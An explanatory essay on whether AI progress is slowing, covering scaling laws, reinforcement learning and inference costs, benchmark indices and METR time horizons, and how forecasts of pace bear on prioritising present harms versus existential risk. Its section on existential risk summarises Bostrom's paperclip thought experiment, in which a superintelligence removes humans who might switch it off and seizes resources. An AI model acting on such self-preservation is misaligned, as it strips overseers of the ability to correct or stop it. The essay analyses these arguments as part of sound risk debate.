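# AI's pace of progress, its present harms and the priority of existential risk

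## What is the dispute about?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, two worries about generative AI have grown. One is about the harm it already does through deceptive content, the unlicensed use of writers' and artists' work, and lost jobs. The other is about existential risk, the chance that far more capable systems will drive humanity extinct or permanently ruin its future. Money, researchers and legislators' time are limited, so people who take both worries seriously have to decide how to divide them between the two. Many base that decision on a prediction of how fast AI will improve.

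The version that starts from slow progress has four steps:

1. Scaling, which means improving models by using more computation, more data and larger networks, brings diminishing returns: each further unit of input buys less improvement than the last.
2. So very powerful AI is distant or unlikely.
3. So existential risk from AI is small, or at any rate not urgent.
4. So effort should go to present harms.

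People who expect rapid gains follow the same steps to the opposite conclusion. They expect scaling and related methods to keep producing gains, so they think AI that matches or exceeds human researchers may arrive within a few years. They conclude that existential risk is high and the time left to reduce it is short, so effort should go there first and only what remains should go to present harms.

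Each "so" depends on an unstated premise. Step 1 may be true on one measure and false on another, since a model's prediction error can fall more slowly per dollar while the length of the jobs it completes keeps growing. Judging whether progress has slowed as of late 2026 therefore requires first defining "diminishing returns". Step 2 follows only if scaling is the main route to powerful AI and people can predict some way ahead where it will lead. The record of earlier forecasts, both of slowdown and of rapid gains, helps show how far to trust such predictions. Step 3 follows only if later or weaker AI means less existential risk. It also combines separate claims about the size of a risk and its timing, since a risk can be large but distant, or small but close.

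Step 4 requires the most assumptions. Present harms to public information, to the owners of creative work and to workers must be large enough to deserve the effort. Work on these harms and work on existential risk must compete for the same attention, money and lawmaking, or nobody has to choose between them. And the expected pace of AI must be a sound basis for dividing effort between the two. Someone can also accept step 4 and reject all the earlier steps, because they think a translator who has lost her income has a claim to help whatever happens to scaling.

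### Models, training and tests

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a neural network. It produces its output through a very long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Training means finding good values for those numbers. The network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage of text. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of words. Researchers predict a model's error at this stage from its size, data and computation, using fitted formulas called scaling laws. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and code.

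Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark, OSWorld, consists of tasks on an ordinary computer. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on the field, shows accuracy on OSWorld rising from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, against a human baseline of about 72%. These scores measure performance only on those tasks under those conditions, and much of the argument about pace is over how well they predict performance in paid work.

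Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey written as a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide AI risks into three classes. Misalignment risks arise when a system's goals depart from human intentions, and misuse risks arise when a person deliberately uses AI to do damage. Systemic risks arise from the way many AI systems fit into an economy or a political order, and no single actor intends them. Grey and Segerie warn that most real cases mix the three.

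Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the least precise of the common terms. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) defines it as capability comparable to human intelligence, and artificial superintelligence as capability beyond that. This definition doesn't specify which humans the system is compared with, at which tasks or at what cost. Two forecasters can therefore predict AGI ten years apart mainly because they define it differently.

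### Existential risk, sudden or accumulated

Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life originating on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition covers human extinction or a decline in humanity's potential from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh adopts Ord's narrower wording because most of the AI debate is about humans.

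On either definition, people can survive an existential catastrophe, such as a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove. An event that kills an enormous number of people may not be existential if civilization can rebuild. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic once it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but still permits recovery, and they include the Black Death, which killed about a third of Europe. The distinction matters for priorities because societies usually learn safety from their accidents, and they can't learn from one they never recover from. Some researchers conclude that even a low probability of such an event justifies work in advance. Others answer that a low probability is a poor basis for spending when nobody can measure it.

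The older literature uses two of Bostrom's theses to explain how AI could cause such a catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis is that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, are useful for very different final goals. In Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips removes the humans who might turn it off and uses their matter for paperclips.

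Kasirzadeh calls this picture the decisive hypothesis, because the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event. Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must by its nature be the decisive moment of human history. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions, each survivable, weaken the economy, political institutions and public trust until some ordinary shock sets off an irreversible collapse. The mechanism comes from systems analysis. A disturbance in one place spreads through connections to others, feedback amplifies it, and past some threshold a small push produces a large, abrupt change, as when the failure of one power station brings down a grid.

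Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fabricated media have made rational public discussion nearly impossible, criminals use networked household devices to attack power grids, mass surveillance is almost universal, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these alone ends civilization, but Kasirzadeh argues that together they might leave it unable to withstand the next shock.

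The difference matters a great deal to the four-step argument. If catastrophe requires a superintelligence, then the risk is distant as long as superintelligence is, and step 2 gives step 3 some support. If catastrophe can build up from systems much like today's, spread widely through society, step 3 does not follow. Step 4 also changes, since work against deception or job loss would lower existential risk too. But the accumulative case has its own weaknesses. The 2040 scenario shows that such a path is conceivable but does not estimate its probability, and Kasirzadeh leaves aside how to locate the threshold beyond which damage cannot be repaired. Societies can also recover from damage, and her own diagram shows partial recoveries on the way down. She grants that not every social harm has existential implications. For example, a biased hiring tool can be a serious injustice without contributing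 to a collapse.

### Present harms, and what "near-term" refers to

Present harms are the damage that AI systems are already doing. A voice actor whose clients have replaced her with a synthetic voice has suffered a present harm, and a later slowdown in research would not undo it. A prediction that AI will eliminate half of all office jobs by 2030 is also about employment, but it is a forecast, and like forecasts of catastrophe, it depends on the pace of progress.

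Writers on AI have often called present harms "near-term" and existential risk "long-term". The labels fit as long as everyone assumed that dangerous AI was many decades away, but someone who expects AGI in three years considers an AI catastrophe near-term too. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025), a study of podcast conversations about AI, includes both uses in its catalog of arguments. One entry is that there is no "credible near-term path to superintelligence", and another is that social and economic harms are "concrete and near-term". Two people can therefore agree that "we should focus on near-term risks" but want to spend the money on opposite things, so it is clearer to say "present" or "soon".

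AI's present harms are hard to count. Commentators most often cite a figure from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Stanford HAI charts the 2025 figure as a record.

These figures count reports and do not measure prevalence, the share of people harmed or of uses that cause harm. Use has also grown rapidly. Generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI. Help Net Security observes that more cases enter the record as deployment expands. Without a figure for total use, a 55% rise in reports is compatible with a rising, steady or falling rate of harm per use.

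The incidents counted also vary widely. Grey and Segerie's notable examples include a faked video of the Ukrainian president announcing his surrender and the use of AI to monitor phone calls in American prisons, which differ greatly in the number of people affected and the kind of harm. The database also includes events that nearly caused harm. The total depends heavily on who is counting. According to Help Net Security, a separate monitoring project at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has recently averaged more than 300 incidents a month, close to the database's total for a full year. Some harms are also missed, since a job applicant screened out by a faulty model may never learn of it and so cannot report it. The counts are good evidence that many kinds of harm occur, but they are weak evidence about the trend and cannot settle whether present harms outweigh other concerns.

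### The letters of 2023

The dispute over priorities took its current public form in about ten weeks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter listed both concerns together, with propaganda and automated jobs alongside the loss of control over civilization. It also cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of "stochastic parrots", its term for language models that string words together without reference to meaning.

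The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and their co-authors replied within days and rejected the association. They wrote that the harms of AI are real and present, and that they result from what people and companies do when they deploy automated systems. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and objected that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from these harms. Their case for acting on present harms did not depend on AI progress slowing down.

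At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as a global priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak about the danger. The statement did not mention present harms by name. In a CNN interview that spring, which Kasirzadeh cites, Hinton said that his concerns "are different" from Gebru's, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". By the summer the two concerns had separate spokespeople, and each side had a complaint about the other. Whether talk of extinction draws attention, money or law away from present harms is a factual question that neither letter could settle.

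### Who argues from pace to priority?

Writing down the four-step argument doesn't show how many people make it. Truong and colleagues, three organization scholars, analyzed the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose interviews often last two or three hours. For the December 2025 version of the study, they collected 463 transcripts dating from 2018 to April 2025. One language model cut each transcript into topics. Two others, working separately, summarized what each guest said about AI's risks and effects, identified the conclusions, and listed the premises under each. They sorted the premises into statements of current fact, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and moral judgments, and supplied any premise that a conclusion needed but the guest had left unstated. The first model then compared the two versions and chose one or merged them. This produced 1,130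 conclusions about AI's risks and impacts, each labeled optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.

The study next paired optimists with pessimists on the same topic and looked for the first premise on which each pair disagreed. On existential risk, 1,072 pairs truly disagreed. That first premise was a claim about cause and effect in 37% of them, a forecast in 27%, and a moral judgment in barely 1%. In a later revision with far more pairs, the shares are 40%, 26% and 11%. Differences over values are a minority source of disagreement in both versions, but their share depends on the method. Guests also left more than 90% of their moral premises unspoken, so the models had to infer them. The extraction step's reliability score of 0.78 measures how well the models agreed with one another, which is a weaker test than agreement with the guests.

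The revision also lists the arguments and counts who made them. Ten speakers held that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Their argument ends with the claim that an AI catastrophe is "not imminent or credible", which shifts from "not soon" to "not real". Four said the real risk is that AI amplifies social and economic harms. Only two argued from distant timelines (late estimates of when AI will reach a given ability) to low urgency, and from there to present concerns. On the other side, nine speakers argued that rapid progress is outpacing safety work, which is the central claim of the mirror argument.

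Several popular arguments did not depend on when advanced AI arrives. Twelve speakers feared a superintelligence whose goals conflict with human survival. Eight thought the danger lies in human misuse rather than in AI acting by itself, and five thought machines without an evolutionary history would have no drive to dominate.

Two is a small number, but it comes from only one podcast. Of the guests who discussed AI risk in the first version, more than 60% were academics or technology executives, about 88% were men, and few came from public policy. Many of the critics who most emphasize present harms work outside those circles, so the argument may well be more common among them than among Fridman's guests.

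The wording of the two speakers' chain of reasoning is more informative than the count. They start from the premise that the risk may be centuries away, and infer that action now would hardly affect it and that people in the future will be better placed to act. This argument is strong if the danger is three hundred years away, but much weaker if it is twenty years away, because the laws, companies and technical habits that will shape such AI systems are already forming, and many of the people who would have to act are already at work.

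## What does it mean for scaling to bring diminishing returns?

The argument that AI progress will be slow begins with the claim that scaling brings diminishing returns. In one sense, researchers have known this since they fitted the first scaling laws, and the companies that train large models plan around it. Whether diminishing returns mean that very powerful AI is far off depends on how fast the returns shrink and on what else developers can do with their computing power.

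### The law and its constants

In 2022 researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and looked for a formula that would predict each model's error. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, settled on this one:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, the standard measure of prediction error. It is low when the model gives a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain how a stranger's sentence will continue. The other two terms make up the reducible error. A/N^a comes from the network's limited size, and B/D^b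 comes from the limited amount of training text. A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

The published exponents are 0.34 for size and 0.28 for text. Doubling the parameters therefore removes about 21% of the size term. The next doubling adds twice as many parameters and removes about 21% of what is left.

Training computation, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, so for a given C, a larger network trains on less text. If a developer balances the two in the best way, the reducible error is proportional to C^(−ab/(a+b)). With the published exponents, ab/(a+b) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the computation allows roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens, and it cuts the reducible error by about 30%, since 10^−0.154 is about 0.70. Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90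 times the computation, and halving it again takes more than 8,000 times the original amount.

Dividing a computing budget badly between network size and training text wastes much of it. A scaling law from 2020 had led developers to build very large networks and train them on comparatively little text. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a network a quarter of Gopher's size, on four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

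The constants needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and color of the dots in a published chart, and found that the original formula fitted them poorly. Rounding the exponents for publication had caused part of the problem. The original fitting program had also stopped too early, as a lead author on the 2022 paper later confirmed. The table shows both sets of constants, with the results of the same arithmetic in the last two rows.

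| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| a (size) | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| b (text) | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Cut in reducible error from 10 times the computation | 30% | 34% |
| Computation needed to halve reducible error | about 90 times | about 50 times |

The refit is probably the better guide. It implies that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the original constants imply about 70. Returns diminish steeply in both versions. But a modest change in one exponent nearly halves the resources needed to halve the error, so long-range extrapolations from these formulas deserve some caution.

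### Three claims under one name

In its mildest sense, "diminishing returns" means that returns shrink as the scaling law has always predicted. This is true, and people who train models already know this.

A stronger claim is that returns have become worse than the law predicts. In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, Orion, had missed its performance target, and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns. In Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, the economist Scott Sumner connected the report to his own doubts. He wrote that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not know even twice as much after a hundred more. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, answered in the comments that the returns had diminished "right from the start" and that developers had used the measured rate of decline to design their models. The rumors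 mattered only because they suggested a shortfall beyond that rate. Gwern's *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* argues that the phrase should mean results worse than an extrapolation of the known laws.

Gwern's comments also list what such a shortfall might consist of:

- The training run could have failed for technical reasons.
- The model could have trained normally but predicted text less well than expected.
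- The developer could have used only about ten times GPT-4's computation, when earlier generations had made much larger jumps.
- The model could have predicted text as well as expected without scoring better on benchmarks.
- The scores could have improved without users finding the model more useful.

A failed run or a late data center is a temporary problem, but the whole strategy of scaling would be undermined if models kept getting better at predicting text without becoming more capable. Journalists who report that a model "disappointed" rarely distinguish between these cases.

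The third claim is that each dollar buys a smaller gain in useful ability than the last. Toby Ord develops it in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much computation as the model before, and Ord remarks that in most of life we would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement. By the 2022 law, a 70-fold increase cuts reducible error roughly in half, if the developer divides the computation well. Ord also calculates that halving the error takes a million times the computation. He uses the 2020 law, which has no separate term for irreducible error, so his figure is for halving the total error, while the figure of 50 to 90 times is for halving only the reducible part.

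Ord then separates progress per dollar from progress per year. At the start of 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute where Besiroglu and colleagues did the refit, estimated that training computation was growing fourfold each year and that better algorithms were cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together these increase effective computation twelvefold each year. At that pace reducible error would halve in a little under two years, and again at the same interval for as long as the inputs kept growing. Progress can therefore look steady from year to year even as each dollar buys much less of it. Ord adds that the amount users are willing to pay may rise much faster than technical quality, so the financial returns to scaling could even increase.

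### Why error is a poor guide to ability

With the refitted constants, the law gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the computation would lower the loss to 1.92. The probability the model assigns to the right next token, taken as a geometric average, would rise from about 13.9% to about 14.6%. On its face, this is a tiny gain for a tenfold increase in computation.

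But the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens take little skill to predict. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and the model's probability for the correct answer rises from 10% to 90%. The model has gone from nearly useless at arithmetic to fairly reliable, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.002. Slightly better guesses about punctuation could lower the loss by the same amount, and nobody would notice them.

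Small improvements in reliability can make a large difference on long tasks. Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a job in many steps, fails at 1% of steps and cannot recover. It completes a 100-step job 37% of the time. If the failure rate falls to 0.5%, it completes the job 61% of the time, and the length of job it completes half the time doubles, from about 69 steps to about 138. On a five-step job, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 95% to about 97.5%. The same change can therefore look like a breakthrough on a test of long tasks and a plateau on a test of short ones. This is a simplification, because real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, but Ord has proposed a similar model. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, a 2026 forum discussion of his essays, summarizes the model as explaining agents' lower success rates on longer tasks by a constant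 chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, uses this idea to measure progress.

DeepMind's comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher shows this unevenness. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in every category of a large test collection. On MMLU, it scored 70% in anatomy, up from Gopher's 56%, but 32% in college mathematics, down from Gopher's 37%. Chance may explain some of these differences, since many of the subject tests are short. Even so, nobody could have predicted the anatomy gain from the loss curve.

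Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) argue in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* that the claim that error falls with computation according to a power law is testable. They argue that the claim that new cognitive abilities emerge as error falls is not, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. This counts against confidently predicting an AI that can work as a researcher by some date because the loss curve is staying on course, or ruling one out because the curve is flattening.

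### Text, money, chips and power

The law describes how much more parameters and more text would improve a model, but developers may not be able to obtain both. In one of DeepMind's projections, a network of one trillion parameters would ideally train on about 27 trillion tokens of text, and a network of ten trillion parameters on about 290 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that if trends continue, training sets will match the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train small models on extra text.

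When a developer divides the budget well, the size term and the text term in the formula are about equal. If the supply of text stopped growing, the text term would stop shrinking, and even an infinitely large network could remove only the size term, which is about half of the reducible error.

This limit is less firm than it sounds. Villalobos and colleagues point to machine-generated text, learning from fields where data are plentiful, and methods that learn more from each token as possible ways around it. Their estimate also covers only public text. Gwern noted in 2024 that the papers describing large models reported a few million books in the training data, while Google Books held perhaps a few hundred million. He added that companies with billions of dollars could license archives or pay people to write, though the owners of such text increasingly dispute its use. Gwern also recalled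 a popular but false claim between 2020 and 2022 that models had already used up all the text.

Money is a harder limit. The cost of a given amount of AI computation has fallen by about 30% a year. If the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year, their cost grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year, or more than 170 over five years. A developer with a fixed budget, relying on cheaper chips alone, would have to wait eleven to thirteen years for enough computation to halve the reducible error. Investors have so far supplied the money. The investor Dubach (2026) writes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that the largest cloud companies were committing another $500 billion to AI hardware. But spending on that scale can't keep multiplying for many years, and chip production and electricity supply have to grow with it. If developers stay on the curve only by multiplying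 their inputs, progress will slow when growth in those inputs slows, even if the scaling law holds perfectly.

### Reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on two other ways of using computation. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers and an algorithm adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely. The other is inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on an answer. Reasoning models use it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they reply. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described the change as a normal part of scaling. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes him as saying that every so often "the underlying thing that is being scaled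 changes a bit".

The new methods also have diminishing returns, which Ord tried to measure in *How Well Does RL Scale?* in October 2025. He started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference-time compute. OpenAI's chart for its next model, o3, fits this pattern, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

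Ord attributes the impressive early gains from reinforcement learning to how little was used at first. It initially added about 1% to the cost of training a model, so using ten times as much raised the total by only about 10%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as all the earlier training, a further tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5, and each tenfold increase after that multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. He estimated, more roughly, that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. This would require replacing each chip in one of the world's largest data centers with five more data centers of the same size, and running them on five years of the world's electricity.

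This leaves inference-time compute, which a company pays for every time someone asks a question, whereas it pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users. If a model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach its best performance, every use at that level costs 30 times as much. Ord concludes that the industry may have lost its means of turning more computation into more intelligence, and that extra spending now mostly gives models more time to work on each problem.

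Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is the most detailed reply. It accepts that extra inference often improves performance more than extra reinforcement learning does, and that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making longer outputs productive. But it questions the 10,000-fold figure. The charts have few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axis. In a separate study at a much smaller scale, one reinforcement learning algorithm produced more than twice the improvement of another for the same increase in computation. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it cost so little. Ord's estimate may therefore reflect the methods of 2024 and 2025 more than reinforcement learning in general.

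Epoch AI also objects that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. GPT-5.2 had a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability generally falls very roughly five to ten times a year. At the fastest of those rates, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the ability of smaller, cheaper models, which tend to be more brittle in other uses.

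Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because Ord's argument is about the cost of reaching a new level of ability and Epoch AI's is about what happens to that cost afterwards. If so, the most capable systems would be expensive at first and ordinary within a year or two.

### Better algorithms and falling prices

Better algorithms complicate every figure so far, because they change how much computation a given result takes. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that a year of algorithmic progress cuts that amount to a third, but that each further improvement still requires multiplying the computation by the same factor. Changing the exponents would matter far more. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to try, and noted that theory allows values up to about one half for some simpler systems. If both exponents were 0.5, halving the reducible error would take 16 times the computation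 rather than 50 or 90. Nobody can reliably predict such a discovery, which is one reason a scaling law alone cannot establish that powerful AI is distant.

Sara Hooker, a former head of Cohere Labs and research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticizes scaling more broadly in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the relationship between training computation and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. According to Dubach, she also finds the same systematic trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models.

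These examples are good evidence that counting parameters is a poor way to judge a model. They are weaker evidence against scaling computation, since training a small network on enough text can also take a great deal of computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now deliberately train small models well past the 20 tokens per parameter that would minimize error for a given training budget, because small models cost less to run. The larger models in Hooker's pairs are also older, so the comparison shows that methods improved but not what the newer methods would achieve with more computation. Her argument is strongest against those who treat size as a measure of ability, including some regulators. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) had already questioned rules that apply only to models trained with more than a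 set amount of computation.

The best data for the claim about ability per dollar come from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper combines archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), a mock version of AIME, and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). The resulting cost of running each model on the whole test is a better measure than the price per token because newer models often use many more tokens.

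The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute roughly a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, after separating out cheaper hardware and stronger competition between suppliers. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. The two trends are compatible. If each unit of inference becomes ten times cheaper, but the next small gain in accuracy takes a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times more than before.

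Holding the cost of running the test constant cuts the rate of improvement on GPQA-Diamond by about half, and the best score available below a given price has leveled off. The extra spending made much less difference on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, where the best models improved only 14% and 12% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that math and coding gained more from reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly raise the cost of each use. The evidence is thin in places. The price trend for SWE-bench Verified rests on 13 data points and is consistent with no fall in price. The frontier analysis for GPQA-Diamond includes only seven record-setting models, and adjusting for price makes no difference within that group.

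Whether a dollar now buys less ability depends on which ability. Matching last year's best performance costs far less than it did last year, but reaching the newest performance costs more and more. The rising cost at the frontier matters to people who fear a system that surpasses human researchers, since it may delay or restrict such a system. Falling prices matter more to those concerned about fraud or lost jobs, because existing abilities could keep spreading even after the frontier had stalled.

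## Is AI progress slowing down?

By the measures available in November 2026, the best AI models were improving at least as fast as in the two previous years, and a close study of one company found it was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before. People who see a slowdown also have evidence. Data and computation are getting harder to supply, AI agents fail at much of the ordinary work they attempt, and company records show they are far less capable than their benchmark scores suggest. Most of that evidence, though, is about how good AI is or how hard further gains will be, rather than how fast AI is improving. A model that finishes only a third of the jobs its developers hoped it would is a disappointment, but if the previous year's model finished a tenth of them, progress has been rapid.

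### Is scaling running out of resources?

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. Its third report came out on 10 November 2026. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the panel of 12, which included Sara Hooker. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that scaling is running short of new high-quality data and that computation for the largest models costs too much. The panel also writes that "AI is not yet paying its way" and finds no sign of its economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

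*AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the AI100 panel's 12 main conclusions. The first is that constraints on scaling are moving the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute. In the last, the panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and expects the next five to be just as surprising if it continues. The panel therefore describes a change of method rather than a slowdown, though Ord's estimates of the cost of reinforcement learning suggest that the new methods may also reach limits.

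The remark about paying its way is also weak evidence of slower progress, because a technology can improve quickly while its owners' spending grows even faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue (not profit) of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. The acceleration is partly due to combining companies that grow at different rates. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- or fourfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share of revenue rises, even if neither company grows any faster.

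Better evidence on scaling comes from a graph that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in autumn 2026. It shows the loss, or prediction error, of the company's successive models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training and from reasoning models. The loss starts to improve again with GPT-5.3. It is far lower for GPT-6.2 than for GPT-5.2, and lower still for an unreleased model.

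Toby Ord suspects that the shape of this graph is an artifact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on a small amount of text, and models that divide text into tokens differently are hard to compare. If the graph is roughly right, people who thought in 2024 that pretraining had stalled had a point about OpenAI, but were wrong if they concluded that AI had stalled. Pachocki told reporters at the release of GPT-5.5 that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. He also promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term". OpenAI has a commercial incentive to promise this, but his later graph fits the promise.

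### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. To address this, Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. Researchers can then compare models tested on different benchmarks, and the scale can continue upward as harder benchmarks replace saturated ones.

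The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows no slowdown. Epoch AI puts its rise at 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the company's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). This is about a sixth faster, though the two figures cover different models and periods.

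Epoch AI has also tested whether progress sped up, using data from 2023 onward. On three of the four measures it examined, including the ECI, it found strong evidence that progress had accelerated rather than followed a single straight line. The best fit used one line for reasoning models and another for all other models. The line for reasoning models began with a one-time jump in performance and was two to three times as steep. Several other curves fit individual measures about as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain. The first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, at about the same time as reports that OpenAI's Orion had disappointed.

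The index has its own weaknesses. Its points are arbitrary units, so a steady rise of 14 points a year could mean large or small practical gains. Most of the underlying tests have answers that a program can check, and developers train their models on that kind of problem. When most tests are saturated, the newest models' scores depend on the few that are still hard.

### How METR measures time horizons

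The best-known chart of AI progress measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed this measure, called the time horizon, as a common scale for models of very different ability. The paper comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for AI companies and the public. METR first has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer for humans. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

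The horizon therefore measures difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The human times come from people new to the task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who knew the project would probably need less time.

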